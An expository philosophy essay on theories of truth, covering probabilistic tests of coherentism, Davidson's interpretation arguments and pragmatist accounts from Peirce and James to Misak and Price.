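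If we hear only one witness, who names Jack, the probability that Jack is guilty is r. Now suppose that both name Jack. If he did it, the probability of getting these two reports is r². If some other particular suspect did it, both witnesses have made the same mistake, and the probability of that is ((1−r)/9)². There are nine such suspects, so by Bayes's theorem the probability that Jack is guilty is

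r² / (r² + (1−r)²/9).

The same reasoning gives the figures for three witnesses.

| r | One witness names Jack | Two name Jack | Three name Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

If two witnesses who are each right only three times in ten both name Jack, he is more likely guilty than not. But witnesses who guess at random are right one time in ten, and his guilt is no more likely than before, however many of them name him. If the witnesses do worse than guessing, their agreement is evidence that he is innocent. The reports agree perfectly in every row, so the differences between the rows come entirely from the witnesses' reliability. Agreement makes a claim more likely to be true only if the witnesses are already more reliable than chance.

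Lewis accepted this, but BonJour denied it in 1985. He thought that if enough independent witnesses agreed, we would have to conclude that they were telling the truth, even if no single report had any credibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherentist justification, Michael Huemer argued against him in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. A witness whose report has no credibility is equally likely to make it whether Jack is guilty or innocent, so the report doesn't change the probability of his guilt. If the witnesses are independent, the probability of both reports is the product of their separate probabilities, so the two reports together are also equally likely either way and don't change the probability of guilt.

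Huemer later decided that this proof does not refute coherentism about justification. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he argues that a coherentist can accept a weaker condition than independence, namely that once one witness has named Jack, the other is more likely to name him if he is guilty than if he is innocent. Suppose that each witness is right only one time in ten, but that when both are wrong they never name the same person. One report is then worthless on its own, but two that agree must be true. The example is consistent, but it is hard to see what could stop the witnesses from naming the same wrong person unless somebody had coached them.

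Huemer also noticed that on these assumptions, Jack's guilt becomes slightly more likely if *neither* witness names him, which is absurd. To avoid this, he proposes a different account, on which a single report lacks credibility if it leaves the probability of guilt unchanged when the other witness fails to back it up. Agreement can then raise the probability without the absurd result. But suppose one witness has named Jack and the other has yet to speak. If the other agrees, Jack's guilt becomes more likely, and if not, it stays as likely as it was before either spoke. So the first report already makes his guilt somewhat more likely, which is the kind of credibility that, according to the original proof, a single report must have. A coherentist can say that this credibility derives from the prospect of agreement, but it still depends on a connection between what the witnesses say and who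 did it.

None of this is a problem for a correspondence theorist, because perception and memory only have to be somewhat better than guessing for their agreement to count as evidence. A coherentist who hopes to justify beliefs by coherence alone has another problem besides the proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherentism points out that we can use the witnesses' agreement only if we are justified in believing that they said what they did, and a foundationalist will say that this justification does not come from coherence.

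### The detective and the twin

Philosophers call coherence truth-conducive if more of it makes truth more likely. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be wholly true. In their example, a detective believes that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder. Dunnit had a motive, and several witnesses say they saw him do it, but another credible witness says she saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective's beliefs fit together badly. Then he finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. Adding the belief about the twin makes the set more coherent but less likely to be wholly true, because now all the old beliefs must be true and Dunnit must also have a twin whom the witness saw.

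Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepts the calculation but thinks we should ask whether particular beliefs become more likely to be true, not whether the whole set does. He argues that wanting true beliefs is different from wanting a set of beliefs with no false ones, since the best way to get such a set would be to believe almost nothing. If Dunnit has a twin, it is more likely that Dunnit did it, and none of the detective's other original beliefs becomes less likely.

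Merricks is right that a theory of justification should not penalise people for having many beliefs. However, his calculation assumes that the twin exists. A detective who made up a twin would have an equally coherent set of beliefs and no better reason to think Dunnit guilty. The detective in the story, by contrast, has evidence for the twin, but Klein and Warfield's calculation leaves evidence out.

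Luc Bovens and Olsson made this point in 2002. The encyclopedia's entry on coherentist justification illustrates it with a simpler case, in which Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly, and Rick then reports that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose, for illustration, that Tweety is picked at random from 1,000 animals, made up of 10 penguins, 10 other flightless birds, 490 birds that fly and 490 flightless animals that are not birds. Before any reports, the probability that Tweety is a flightless bird is 0.02, and the probability that Tweety is a penguin is 0.01. Suppose also that Jane and Carl are each right 80% of the time, and that Rick says "penguin" of 80% of penguins and 1% of other animals. Given Jane's and Carl's reports, the probability that both are right is about 0.08. Given all three reports, the probability that all three are right is about 0.76, so the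 larger set of claims, though less probable before the reports, is much more likely to be true given the evidence for it.

### Measuring coherence

To find out whether greater coherence makes truth more likely in general, we need a way to measure it. Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999 to divide the probability that all the propositions are true by what that probability would be if they were independent:

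C(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

A value above 1 means that the propositions are true together more often than expected by chance. David Glass and Olsson independently proposed measuring overlap instead, by dividing the probability that all the propositions are true by the probability that at least one is. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, combine the two ideas by dividing the overlap by what it would be if the propositions were independent. The table applies all three measures to what two witnesses might say about the ten suspects.

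| What the witnesses say | Shogenji | Overlap | Hartmann and Trpin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "Jack" | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Both say "one of these five", meaning the same five | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "Jack or James" and "Jack or Mary" | 2.5 | 0.33 | 3 |
| "Jack" and "James" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shogenji's measure is higher when witnesses agree on something specific, whereas the overlap measure gives every case of full agreement the same value. The two measures rank the second and third pairs of reports differently, and Hartmann and Trpin's measure scores them equally. Olsson has suggested that overlap measures how far the witnesses agree and Shogenji's formula measures how striking their agreement is. That seems plausible, but it means that "more coherent" is ambiguous.

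### The impossibility results

Two theorems imply that choosing a better measure will not make coherence truth-conducive. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved one in 2003, and Olsson proved the other in 2005. Both assume conditions that should favour coherence: the witnesses are independent, each has some credibility, and we compare sets of reports with other things equal. Both also assume that a set's coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the reports say, not on who makes them. Under these assumptions, there are two sets of reports whose order of probability changes with the reliability of the witnesses. A measure of coherence that ignores reliability has to rank the two sets in the same order at every level of reliability, so it ranks them wrongly at some level.

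In an example in the style of Bovens and Hartmann, sets S and T each contain three propositions and each have a 0.1 probability of being wholly true. In S, the probability that exactly one proposition is false is 0.2, and the probability that all three are false is 0.7. In T, the probabilities of exactly one, two and three false propositions are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. Three witnesses report one proposition each. Less reliable witnesses are twice as likely to make a report if it is true as if it is false, and more reliable witnesses are ten times as likely.

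Olsson's proof uses only two witnesses who say the same thing, but varies how likely their story was to begin with. Suppose a witness who saw the crime names the culprit, and one who didn't names a suspect at random. We can compare agreement when there are two suspects with agreement when there are ten. The less reliable witnesses each have a 2/9 chance of having seen the crime (so r is 0.3 with ten suspects), and the more reliable ones have a 1/2 chance.

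| Probability that the reports are true | Less reliable witnesses | More reliable witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Set S | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Set T | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Agreement on one of two suspects | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on one of ten suspects | 0.62 | 0.93 |

With less reliable witnesses, S is more likely to be true than T, and agreement is better evidence when there are two suspects than when there are ten. With more reliable witnesses, T is more likely to be true, and agreement is better evidence when there are ten suspects. Shogenji's measure always gives agreement on one of ten suspects a higher coherence score than agreement on one of two, so it is wrong about the less reliable witnesses. The overlap measure gives both the same score, as it does every case of full agreement. Olsson's theorem does not cover measures like this, but Bovens and Hartmann's does, because they require equally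 coherent sets to be equally likely to be true.

The theorems refute the general rule that, other things being equal, the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true. They do not show that agreement is worthless, since in all four rows of the table the reports are much more likely to be true than they were before anyone spoke.

### Replies to the impossibility results

Huemer questions the assumption that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. If two people independently name Jack, the content is the same as if one person names him twice, but nobody thinks that repeating yourself adds support. He also thinks that "other things being equal" should require each proposition in one set to be as likely beforehand as its counterpart in the other. Neither comparison in the table meets that condition, and the theorems no longer follow once it is required.

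The encyclopedia's entry warns that if we hold enough things fixed, coherence will be truth-conducive by definition. When two witnesses agree on a single claim, for instance, nothing is left to vary once we fix their reliability and the claim's prior probability. Shogenji's *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?* studies a simple model in which this happens. In the model, the probability of a hypothesis depends entirely on its prior probability and how strongly each piece of evidence bears on it separately.

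Other philosophers accept the theorems and defend a more modest connection between coherence and truth. Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, argues that coherence implies some increase in the probability of truth, though the increase may be small. In computer simulations, Staffan Angere found that greater coherence usually came with greater probability for almost all the measures with independent support. Hartmann and Trpin think coherence is probably our best guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence. Any of these claims would be a reason to prefer the more coherent of two accounts, but wouldn't guarantee that it is the more likely one.

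*Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry* (Trpin and Justin, 2025) uses simulations to study when people should reject evidence because it fits badly with their beliefs. This worked well in 2011, when physicists rejected an experiment's apparent finding that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, which turned out to be caused by a faulty cable connection. But after Robert Millikan published a slightly wrong value for the charge of the electron in 1913, later researchers played down more accurate measurements because they disagreed with his.

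The simulated agents had to learn how strongly clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass depend on one another. They made 100 observations in each of 50 rounds. Ordinary agents accepted all the evidence, while coherence agents rejected any batch that would have made their most probable picture of the world less coherent. When many observations contained random errors and the agents had started with fairly accurate beliefs, the coherence agents ended up closer to the truth. When errors were rare, rejecting evidence mostly slowed them down. When some of the evidence came from a biased source, such as a sprinkler company playing down the effect of rain, the coherence agents almost always did worse, and in one run an agent moved steadily away from the truth. All three measures of coherence gave similar results.

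These results agree with the example of the witnesses, since rejecting incoherent evidence helped most when the beliefs it protected were already good. The agents also knew from the start which things depend on which, whereas real inquirers often have to find that out. So anyone who relies on coherence as a test needs a reason to think our beliefs have some tendency to be true before we check how they fit together. Davidson thought the nature of belief provides such a reason.

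### Davidson's argument from interpretation

Davidson held that "belief is in its nature veridical", meaning that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. If he was right, we may presume that a person's belief is true when it coheres with most of that person's other beliefs. This would answer Blanshard's question about why pursuing coherence should lead to truth.

One of his arguments concerns how we find out what other people believe. Suppose Jill is trying to understand a man whose language nobody has translated. She can observe which sentences he accepts and in what circumstances. But whether he accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes, and she knows neither. If he says "miv" whenever a cat appears, she could take the word to mean "teapot" and conclude that he constantly mistakes cats for teapots. But if she allowed errors of that sort, any interpretation would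 fit anything he said. So she has to assume that he is mostly right about obvious things, and that his simplest sentences are about whatever regularly prompts him to accept them. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

This implies that Jill will find the man mostly right *by her own standards*. It doesn't follow that he is right, because they might both make the same mistakes. Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, follows Barry Stroud in separating two claims. The first is that nobody could correctly interpret a speaker while regarding most of the speaker's beliefs as false. The second is that nobody's beliefs could be mostly false. The need for charity supports only the first.

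Davidson tried to show that the man's beliefs really are mostly true by imagining an omniscient interpreter, who knows everything about the world and about what causes people to accept sentences. This interpreter would use the same method as Jill, so would find the man mostly right. Since everything the interpreter believes is true, the man really would be mostly right. But there may be no such interpreter. The argument shows only what the man's beliefs would be like if an omniscient being could interpret them, and we need a further reason to think that his actual beliefs are like that. Davidson gave up the argument in 1999, calling it one of his "sorties into science fiction", and said that if the case could be made with an omniscient interpreter, it could be made better without one.

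Stroud thinks the claim about interpreters is enough to stop the sceptic. Nobody can consistently believe "I believe that it is raining, and it is not raining", and he thinks we are in a similar position if we try to believe that most of our own beliefs are false. Sosa replies that we can't consistently pick out one of our own beliefs and call it false, but we can consistently think that we *might* be wrong about most things. He gives the example of someone who lists the numbers 2, 5, 7, 3 and 8. None of those numbers could have been greater than 10, but the person might have listed a number that was.

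### Causes and contents

Davidson's other argument depends only on his view that our simplest beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them, not on what an interpreter would think. If someone learned when to accept a sentence by being around fires, the sentence is true when there is a fire. Our simplest beliefs therefore can't be generally false, because if something else had regularly caused them, they would have been about that instead. Davidson called the situation in which we learn such sentences triangulation, because it involves a speaker, another person and a thing in the world to which both respond. If Davidson is right, a mind could not be full of beliefs about fires and cats in a world that contained neither, as the sceptic imagines.

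*Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) applies these ideas to statistics. Many statisticians require only that a person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, which lets people start with almost any model of the world. The paper argues that charity and triangulation also constrain these beliefs from outside. For instance, when Jane hears Joe describe a football match, she assumes he is right about the shots and the goals. If this is correct, the way we acquire and share beliefs connects them with the world, and coherence has only a supporting role.

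Sosa tests Davidson's argument with a case in which malicious scientists take control of a woman's brain overnight. She wakes up believing that she is in her bedroom and that it is sunny outside. Her words got their meanings from years of dealing with real bedrooms and real sunshine, so these beliefs are still about such things, and they are false. Most of what she believes about history, geography and her own childhood is still true. So Davidson may be right that most of her beliefs must be true, but this does not help her find out whether she is in her bedroom, or help Jack find out whether his shirt is grey.

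One could answer that if most beliefs are true, any particular belief has some presumption in its favour. Sosa objects that this presumption would apply to an astrologer's beliefs as much as to an astronomer's. The objection is strong against anyone who thinks the presumption is enough for knowledge. But if the presumption only has to give coherence something to amplify, a weak one might be enough, provided that the astrologer's beliefs then agree less well with independent evidence than the astronomer's do. The example of the witnesses shows that the presumption for each belief would also have to be independent of the presumption for the others. The victim's senses are now all under the same control, so agreement between what she sees and what she hears isn't independent support.

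Sosa also doubts that the causal premise is necessarily true. To have the concept of fire, a person may only need to be disposed to respond to fires in the right way, and someone could in principle be born with that disposition and never encounter a fire. Davidson later admitted that his argument rests partly on "a view of the way people are". The argument may still be a good one about human beings, but it then relies on knowledge of the world that the sceptic does not grant.

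Davidson accepts that each of our beliefs may be false but denies that all of them may be. Bueno (2005), in *Davidson and Skepticism*, argues that this is inconsistent in classical logic, but the two claims are compatible. In a lottery that must have a winner, any ticket may lose, but they can't all lose. Bueno considers a similar example, in which each speaker at a conference may talk for longer than the average, though not all of them can. He replies that the example makes the cases depend on one another, whereas classical logic treats predicates as independent. But classical logic allows such connections even though it doesn't assume them. Davidson argues that beliefs are connected in this way, because a person can misapply the word "fire" only if they have usually applied it correctly.

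Bueno's other main objection is more serious. Davidson's interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right, so the sceptic can object that the method assumes what it was meant to prove. Davidson would answer that there is no other way to attribute beliefs. Even if so, this again supports only the claim about interpreters, so the case against the sceptic has to rest on the claim that causes determine what beliefs are about. Bueno points out that this claim does not extend to mathematics, since numbers do not cause our beliefs about them.

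### Why Davidson dropped the label

Davidson summed up his view in the slogan "coherence yields correspondence", but in 1987 he said that by coherence he had meant "nothing but consistency". Consistency alone doesn't yield correspondence, since the novel about the bishop is consistent too. In Davidson's argument, the causes of beliefs connect them with truth, and consistency only helps to identify the beliefs that don't fit. Brons concludes that by present standards Davidson's theory is a hybrid of coherentism and foundationalism.

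Davidson also changed his mind about what the argument achieves. In 1983 he thought it gave people a reason to trust their beliefs, because anyone who reflects on what a belief is can see that most of their basic beliefs are true. He later called this a mistake, since it would seem to limit knowledge to people with the correct philosophy. He then held that people are justified in their perceptual beliefs even if they have never heard of the argument, and that what ultimately justifies these beliefs is not itself a reason. This let him keep his thesis that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, while allowing that justification need not come from reasons. Sosa observes that this makes him look like a reliabilist.

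Glanzberg reports that Davidson came to doubt the description "coherence theory of truth". By 1987 Davidson thought every theory of truth was "empty or wrong", and truth was too basic a concept to explain in terms of anything else.

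## Pragmatist accounts: truth as what inquiry and action bear out

Even if Davidson was right that truth is too basic to be explained by anything else, we can still ask what difference it makes to call a belief true. Pragmatists begin with this question, and it gives them an answer to the worry about access. People who believe that the cat is on the mat expect certain things to happen if they look at the mat or try to sit on it, and they can find out whether those things happen without comparing the belief with a fact. They have to rely on perception, which would not satisfy a sceptic, but this is how people ordinarily check their beliefs. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) describes pragmatism about truth as several views that share this method.

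### Peirce and the opinion that inquiry would settle on

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce distinguished three grades of clearness. We reach the first when we are familiar enough with an idea to use it without hesitation, and the second when we can define it in abstract terms. To reach the third, we should consider which effects with conceivable practical bearings we take a thing to have. Our idea of those effects, he held, is "the whole of our conception of the object". This rule is now known as the pragmatic maxim. To call something hard, for example, is to say that many other substances will not scratch it. Peirce based the rule on his view that a belief is a habit of action. If two beliefs would lead to the same actions in all possible circumstances, they are the same belief, just as a tune is still the same tune when played in a different key.

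Peirce approached truth through the concept of reality. He defined the real abstractly as that whose characteristics don't depend on what anybody thinks they are. Even a dream is real in this sense, because what someone dreamt doesn't depend on what anyone now thinks they dreamt. To apply the pragmatic maxim, Peirce asked what effects real things have. He answered that they cause beliefs, so he needed to explain how true beliefs differ from false ones in practice.

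Peirce thought that what people mean by "truth" depends on how they settle their opinions. Someone who chooses beliefs arbitrarily can call them true only to emphasise a determination to keep them. Where an authority decides, "truth" means little more than the official doctrine. Scientists, by contrast, expect people who start from different places to reach the same result. One investigator may measure the speed of light from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons and a third with laboratory apparatus. Their figures differ at first but converge as each improves the method. Peirce concluded that "truth" means the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and that the real is what that opinion represents. By "fated" he meant only that the agreement is sure to happen.

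This seems to contradict his definition of reality, since it makes what is real depend on what people eventually think. Peirce replied that reality is independent of what you or I or any finite number of people think, though not of thought in general. He allowed that people might accept an arbitrary opinion for as long as humanity lasted, but held that it would still be false if another species, investigating after us, would eventually reject it. If a film convinced everyone that Bishop Stubbs died on the gallows, that belief would be true on Young's coherence theory. On Peirce's account it would be false if enough investigation would show the mistake, though it is doubtful that investigation could recover facts that have left no trace.

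The account depends on what *would* happen if inquiry continued, because actual inquiry may stop at any time. Peirce's 1878 view of such claims made this a problem. He imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it, and said that it would not be false to call the diamond soft. He thought that asking what would have happened if someone had pressed it was a question about how to arrange the facts, not a question of fact. By the same reasoning, what an unfinished inquiry would have concluded is not a question of fact either, so on his account most truths would depend on how we choose to arrange the facts. Peirce later gave up this view of the diamond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) quotes him in 1908 identifying truth with the satisfaction that "would ultimately be found" if inquiry were carried to its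 end.

A correspondence theorist will also ask why the measurements of light's speed converge. Peirce wrote that investigation carries people to one conclusion "by a force outside of themselves". The natural explanation is that light has a certain speed and the instruments respond to it. If so, that speed explains why investigators are bound to agree, and it is odd to say that the truth of their opinion *consists* in their being bound to agree. Peirce could still be right that the true opinions are exactly the ones investigators are fated to reach.

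It is also unclear whether he was predicting agreement. In the version the encyclopedia quotes, followers of science are "fully persuaded" that investigation will answer every question they can apply it to. In another version of the essay, they are "animated by a cheerful hope" that it will. Such a prediction would be hard to defend, but the hope alone gives an investigator a reason to keep working on a question.

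### Why correspondence is only nominally correct

According to the encyclopedia's entry, Peirce called the correspondence theory "nominally" correct in 1906, and for that reason "useless". Kant had also called this definition of truth nominal. In the terms of Peirce's earlier essay, it has only the second grade of clearness. Someone who learns that true beliefs agree with reality has not learned how to look for them or why they are worth having. Peirce suggested that instead of wanting to know the "Truth", people should want "a state of belief unassailable by doubt". Such a belief has to hold up under further inquiry, so stubbornness would not count.

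Nobody can complete every possible inquiry, so we can't establish that a belief would survive them all. The advantage of Peirce's account is that it gives us a next step, which is to look for evidence that might overturn the belief. A correspondence theorist can give the same advice, since we need evidence about the cat to find out whether the belief about it matches the facts. But the advice comes from an account of evidence, and Peirce complained that the correspondence definition of truth contributes nothing to it.

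### James on agreement as leading

William James (1907), in *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, accepted that truth means the agreement of ideas with reality but rejected the popular view that every true idea copies its object. If we shut our eyes and think of a clock on the wall, we may get a fair copy of its face, but few of us have anything like a copy of its works, and it is hard to see what an idea of its spring's "elasticity" could copy. Yet such ideas can be true. James therefore proposed that to agree with a reality is "to be guided either straight up to it or into its surroundings", or to deal with it better than if we disagreed.

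In James's example, a starving man lost in the woods sees what looks like a cow-path and thinks of a house at the end of it. He follows the path and finds the house. His idea is verified because it has led him to its object. James wrote, "Truth happens to an idea. It becomes true, is made true by events." He accepted that we need not test every idea ourselves. His audience had never been to Japan but believed it existed, because everything else they knew fitted the belief. He said that truth lives mostly on credit, with beliefs passing from person to person like banknotes as long as nobody challenges them and somebody has verified some of them directly.

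James imagined a critic objecting that the thing on the wall is a clock whether or not anybody checks, so the belief that it is a clock is already true. He answered that calling an unchecked belief true only means that we could verify it. The critic wants truth to explain why the belief works. James compared this to a joke in which someone wonders why the richest people have the most money, when being rich consists in having money. Likewise, "health" is a name for sleeping and digesting well, and a person remains healthy between meals, just as a belief remains true when nobody is verifying it.

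The comparison with wealth doesn't fit the example of the cow-path. The man's idea led him to a house because there was a house at the end of the path. If it had burnt down the night before, he could have followed the path equally well and starved. The presence of the house therefore explains why the idea worked, and a correspondence theorist takes the idea's truth to consist in its relation to that fact. James agreed that there are facts, which he said "are not true. They simply are." But he held that an idea becomes true only when it leads someone to the facts, whereas the correspondence theorist holds that its relation to them already makes it true. Once James also counted ideas that *could* lead us to their objects as true, little of this disagreement remained.

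James's best-known formula is that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". He added that he meant expedient in the long run and on the whole. His example was Ptolemy's astronomy, which was expedient for centuries but which we now call false, or true only within limits. When later experience corrects an opinion, he said, it shows what *was* true even though nobody at the time had reached it. He defined absolute truth as what no further experience will ever change, an ideal point on which our present truths may converge. This definition is close to Peirce's account, but James also wanted to call beliefs true if they work for the time being.

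### Dewey's lock and key

John Dewey eventually almost stopped using the word "truth". The encyclopedia's entry notes that the index to his 527-page *Logic* (1938) lists it only once, for a footnote about Peirce. He used the term "warranted assertibility" instead. According to *Warranted Assertibility*, an assertion is warranted when, in the circumstances, there is enough evidence for it and it provides reliable guidance. If a mechanic says a car won't start because the fuel pump has failed, her assertion becomes warranted once she has tested the pump, replaced it and started the engine. Dewey would have called this scientific inquiry, since he thought science was continuous with cooking and repairing small engines.

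In 1941 he claimed that his was the only view "entitled to be called a correspondence theory of truth". By correspondence he meant answering, "as a key answers to conditions imposed by a lock". The mechanic's conclusion answers to the problem with the car in this sense. The image works because a key does not look like a lock, and whether it opens the lock depends on the lock's shape, not on what anyone hopes.

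Dewey held that a claim is neither true nor false until inquiry has tested it. But a key that fits a lock fits it before anyone has turned it. Likewise, the pump had already failed when the mechanic first suspected it, so by the equivalence schema the proposition that it had failed was already true. Dewey could deny this only because he treated propositions as working hypotheses rather than truthbearers, and applied "true" only to the judgments that conclude an inquiry. If the real cause was instead a loose wire that the mechanic tightened while fitting the new pump, her judgment would be warranted but false, unless "warranted" implies more than that she investigated properly. W. V. Quine thought that Dewey had decided to do without truth and "limp along with warranted belief".

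### Russell's objections

Russell (1910), in *Philosophical Essays*, summed up James's theory as "A truth is anything which it pays to believe." James protested that this misrepresented him, but Russell (1959) wrote in *My Philosophical Development* that he had never been able to see what else James's words could mean.

If truth is usefulness, there can be no useful falsehoods or useless truths, yet there seem to be plenty of both. Jack's belief that river ice is never safe to walk on is false, since the ice is sometimes a metre thick, but it may keep him alive. The truth about how many hairs Tibbles has will never be useful to anyone. James could partly answer both examples. He said that we store up "extra truths" because almost anything may matter one day. He could also say that Jack's belief is not expedient on the whole, because it conflicts with the experience of everyone who has crossed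 thick ice safely. Russell himself conceded that there are few, if any, clear cases of useful false beliefs.

Russell put more weight on the difficulty of judging usefulness. Many French revolutionaries believed Rousseau's doctrines, and this changed the whole of Europe. To decide whether the belief was useful, we would have to work out all of its effects and then agree on which were good. Russell thought it far easier to discover whether there had ever been a social contract. Asay, in *Russell on Truth*, describes Russell's more ordinary example of someone on a platform who sees the express train go by. They know it has gone by, but they may have no idea whether believing this has better consequences than not believing it. Russell concluded that the theory should be rejected because it doesn't "work". The difficulty he raised is a serious objection to recommending the pragmatist theory on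 the grounds that usefulness is easier to check than correspondence.

James could reply that a belief works if it leads to the experiences it predicts, as the idea of the house did, and that he never meant us to add up all its benefits. Someone who believes that the express has gone should expect to wait for it in vain, and can check that. This theory is better, but Russell objected to it too. He said that a scientific hypothesis works when all its verifiable consequences are true, so this kind of working presupposes truth and can't define it. James might answer that the consequences are true because they, too, work. But he also held that the process must end in direct experiences "which somebody's ideas have copied", so when the man sees the house, agreement seems to be copying after all.

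Russell thought pragmatists had confused the meaning of truth with a test for it, and compared them to someone who confuses a library with its catalogue. We consult the catalogue to find out whether a book is in the library. But even if the catalogue contains no mistakes, saying that the book is in the library means that the book is on the shelves, not that the catalogue lists it. Russell applied the point to the belief that other people exist. This belief might always work, and make the believer happier, even if there were no other people. But someone who fears being alone in the universe wants other people to exist, and would not be comforted to learn that believing in them is useful.

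Asay turns this example into an argument from the equivalence schema, like McGinn's argument about snow. If "it is true that other people exist" means that it is useful to believe they exist, then by the schema other people exist if and only if the belief is useful. But the belief could be useful even if no one else existed. A pragmatist could avoid the contradiction by saying that the existence of other people consists in the usefulness of believing in them. But then the usefulness of that belief would consist in the usefulness of believing that it is useful, and so on without end. James did not want to equate existence with usefulness, and called it a slander to suggest that he separated truth from the facts.

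### Whether pragmatists meant to define truth

A more promising reply is that pragmatists were not defining truth. Cheryl Misak, who defends a version of Peirce's account, thinks it is "pointless" to define truth and instead offers what she calls an elucidation, which explains the concept by its connections with practice. Beliefs that are useful but false, or true but not useful, would refute a definition of truth as usefulness, but they don't show that the two are unconnected.

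This defence suits some pragmatists better than others. James wrote that an idea's capacity to be verified is "the meaning of truth, for it is all that truth is known-as", which seems to claim more than a connection between truth and verification. Peirce's 1878 maxim also says that the effects are the *whole* of our conception. However, the Routledge Encyclopedia's entry quotes a later version, which tells us only to "look to the upshot of our concepts" in order to understand them properly. A philosopher who follows the later version can accept that truth has a nature as well as practical effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports a different defence by Susan Haack, who argued in 1976 that the early pragmatists would have rejected any sharp distinction between a definition and a test, because they explained meaning by use. If so, Russell's library example assumes a distinction that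 they denied. The example is still convincing, because people who use catalogues every day know that a listed book can be missing from the shelves.

Early critics also objected that nobody can have a test of truth without first knowing what truth is. This seems too strong, since people tested for acids long before they could say what an acid was.

### Rorty: praise and caution

In the late twentieth century, pragmatists disagreed over how much of the idea of objective truth to keep. Richard Rorty, who kept the least, wrote in 1979 that a truth is just what our peers, other things being equal, will "let us get away with saying", a phrase he later admitted was provocative. Taken literally, his statement implies that a claim could become true because the people around us stopped objecting to it.

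Rorty also described a more modest view, that we can't say what truth is and should only describe how people use the word. They use it to praise, to endorse things in general, as in "everything you said is true", and to caution, as in "what you said is justified, but it might not be true". He admitted that he tended to swing between this view and trying to reduce truth to justification.

The cautionary use of "true" is hard to explain if truth is only what our peers accept. When Jill tells the detective that his suspicion of the butler is justified but may not be true, she is not warning him that his colleagues may object. Rorty could say she means that a better-informed audience might reject it. That is plausible, but an audience can also change for the worse, and a suspicion does not become false because people forget the evidence for it. To say which audiences are better, Rorty would need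 a standard that doesn't depend on what an audience accepts. His more modest view does not require one, because it takes the caution to express only "the banal thought that we might be wrong". But the obvious thing for the detective to be wrong about is who committed the crime.

### Misak: what would stand up to evidence and argument

Misak returned to Peirce's account but left out his claim that inquirers are fated to agree. On her account, a true belief is one that "would withstand doubt, were we to inquire as far as we fruitfully could". This does not require inquiry to end, or everyone to agree about everything. She adds that if we could no longer improve a belief, there would be "no point in withholding the title 'true' from it".

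Her argument begins with assertion. To say that it is true that the cat is on the mat is to say that the cat is on the mat. So we can learn about truth by asking what people commit themselves to when they assert something. If Jack asserts that the cat is on the mat, he takes on an obligation to say what follows from his claim and how someone might check it, and to give reasons if Jill challenges him. If he dismissed all evidence against his claim, it would no longer be clear that he was asserting anything.

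This account is attractive partly because it applies to moral claims without requiring moral facts for them to correspond to. People who say that cruelty is wrong must also give reasons, and Misak holds that moral beliefs must in principle respond to evidence and argument. But if two opposed moral outlooks could both survive all the evidence and argument, she would have to say that neither is true, or explain why surviving is not enough to make a belief true.

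Misak accepts that on this account we are never in a position to judge that a belief *is* true, because we can't know that it would withstand all future inquiry. So her account offers no more of a guarantee than correspondence does. It is also unclear how much about truth we can learn from an account of assertion. Jack must be ready to defend his claim, but it does not follow that the claim's truth consists in how well anyone could defend it. A realist about truth will say that a false belief might withstand every possible challenge because all the evidence against it has disappeared.

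### Price: why disagreement matters

Huw Price answered Rorty by arguing that the distinction between truth and justification makes a difference to practice. Price (2026) recalls presenting the first version, "Truth as Convenient Friction", at a workshop with Rorty in 1999. "Truth as Convenient Friction" compares three norms that speakers might follow, and its argument depends on a community whose members care only about being justified.

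| Norm | An assertion is at fault if | If Jack and Jill contradict each other, must one be at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | the speaker does not believe it | No |
| Personal warrant | the speaker lacks good enough grounds for it | No |
| Truth | it is not true | Yes |

Suppose that people follow only the norms of sincerity and personal warrant. Jack says the cat is on the mat, because he saw it there a minute ago. Jill says the cat is in the garden, because she has just heard it outside. Both are sincere and have good grounds, so neither has done anything wrong by their community's standards. They can let the disagreement stand, as they would if Jack said he was hungry and Jill said she wasn't. Price says that differences of opinion would "simply slide past one another". In Frank Ramsey's phrase, people would only be comparing notes.

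Under the third norm, an assertion can be at fault however sincere and well supported it is, so their disagreement already shows that one of them is wrong. Each therefore has a reason to ask for the other's evidence or to check for themselves. Price calls this effect friction, and it is convenient because arguing improves our opinions. If he is right, a pragmatist has no reason to drop the distinction between truth and justification.

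The norm of warrant provides some friction, but not enough. Once Jack hears what Jill says, he has some evidence that the cat has moved, so he may no longer have good grounds for his own claim. But he could keep his grounds intact by not listening to her, and the first two norms would not make that a mistake. He has a reason to listen only if he wants more than to be justified by his own standards.

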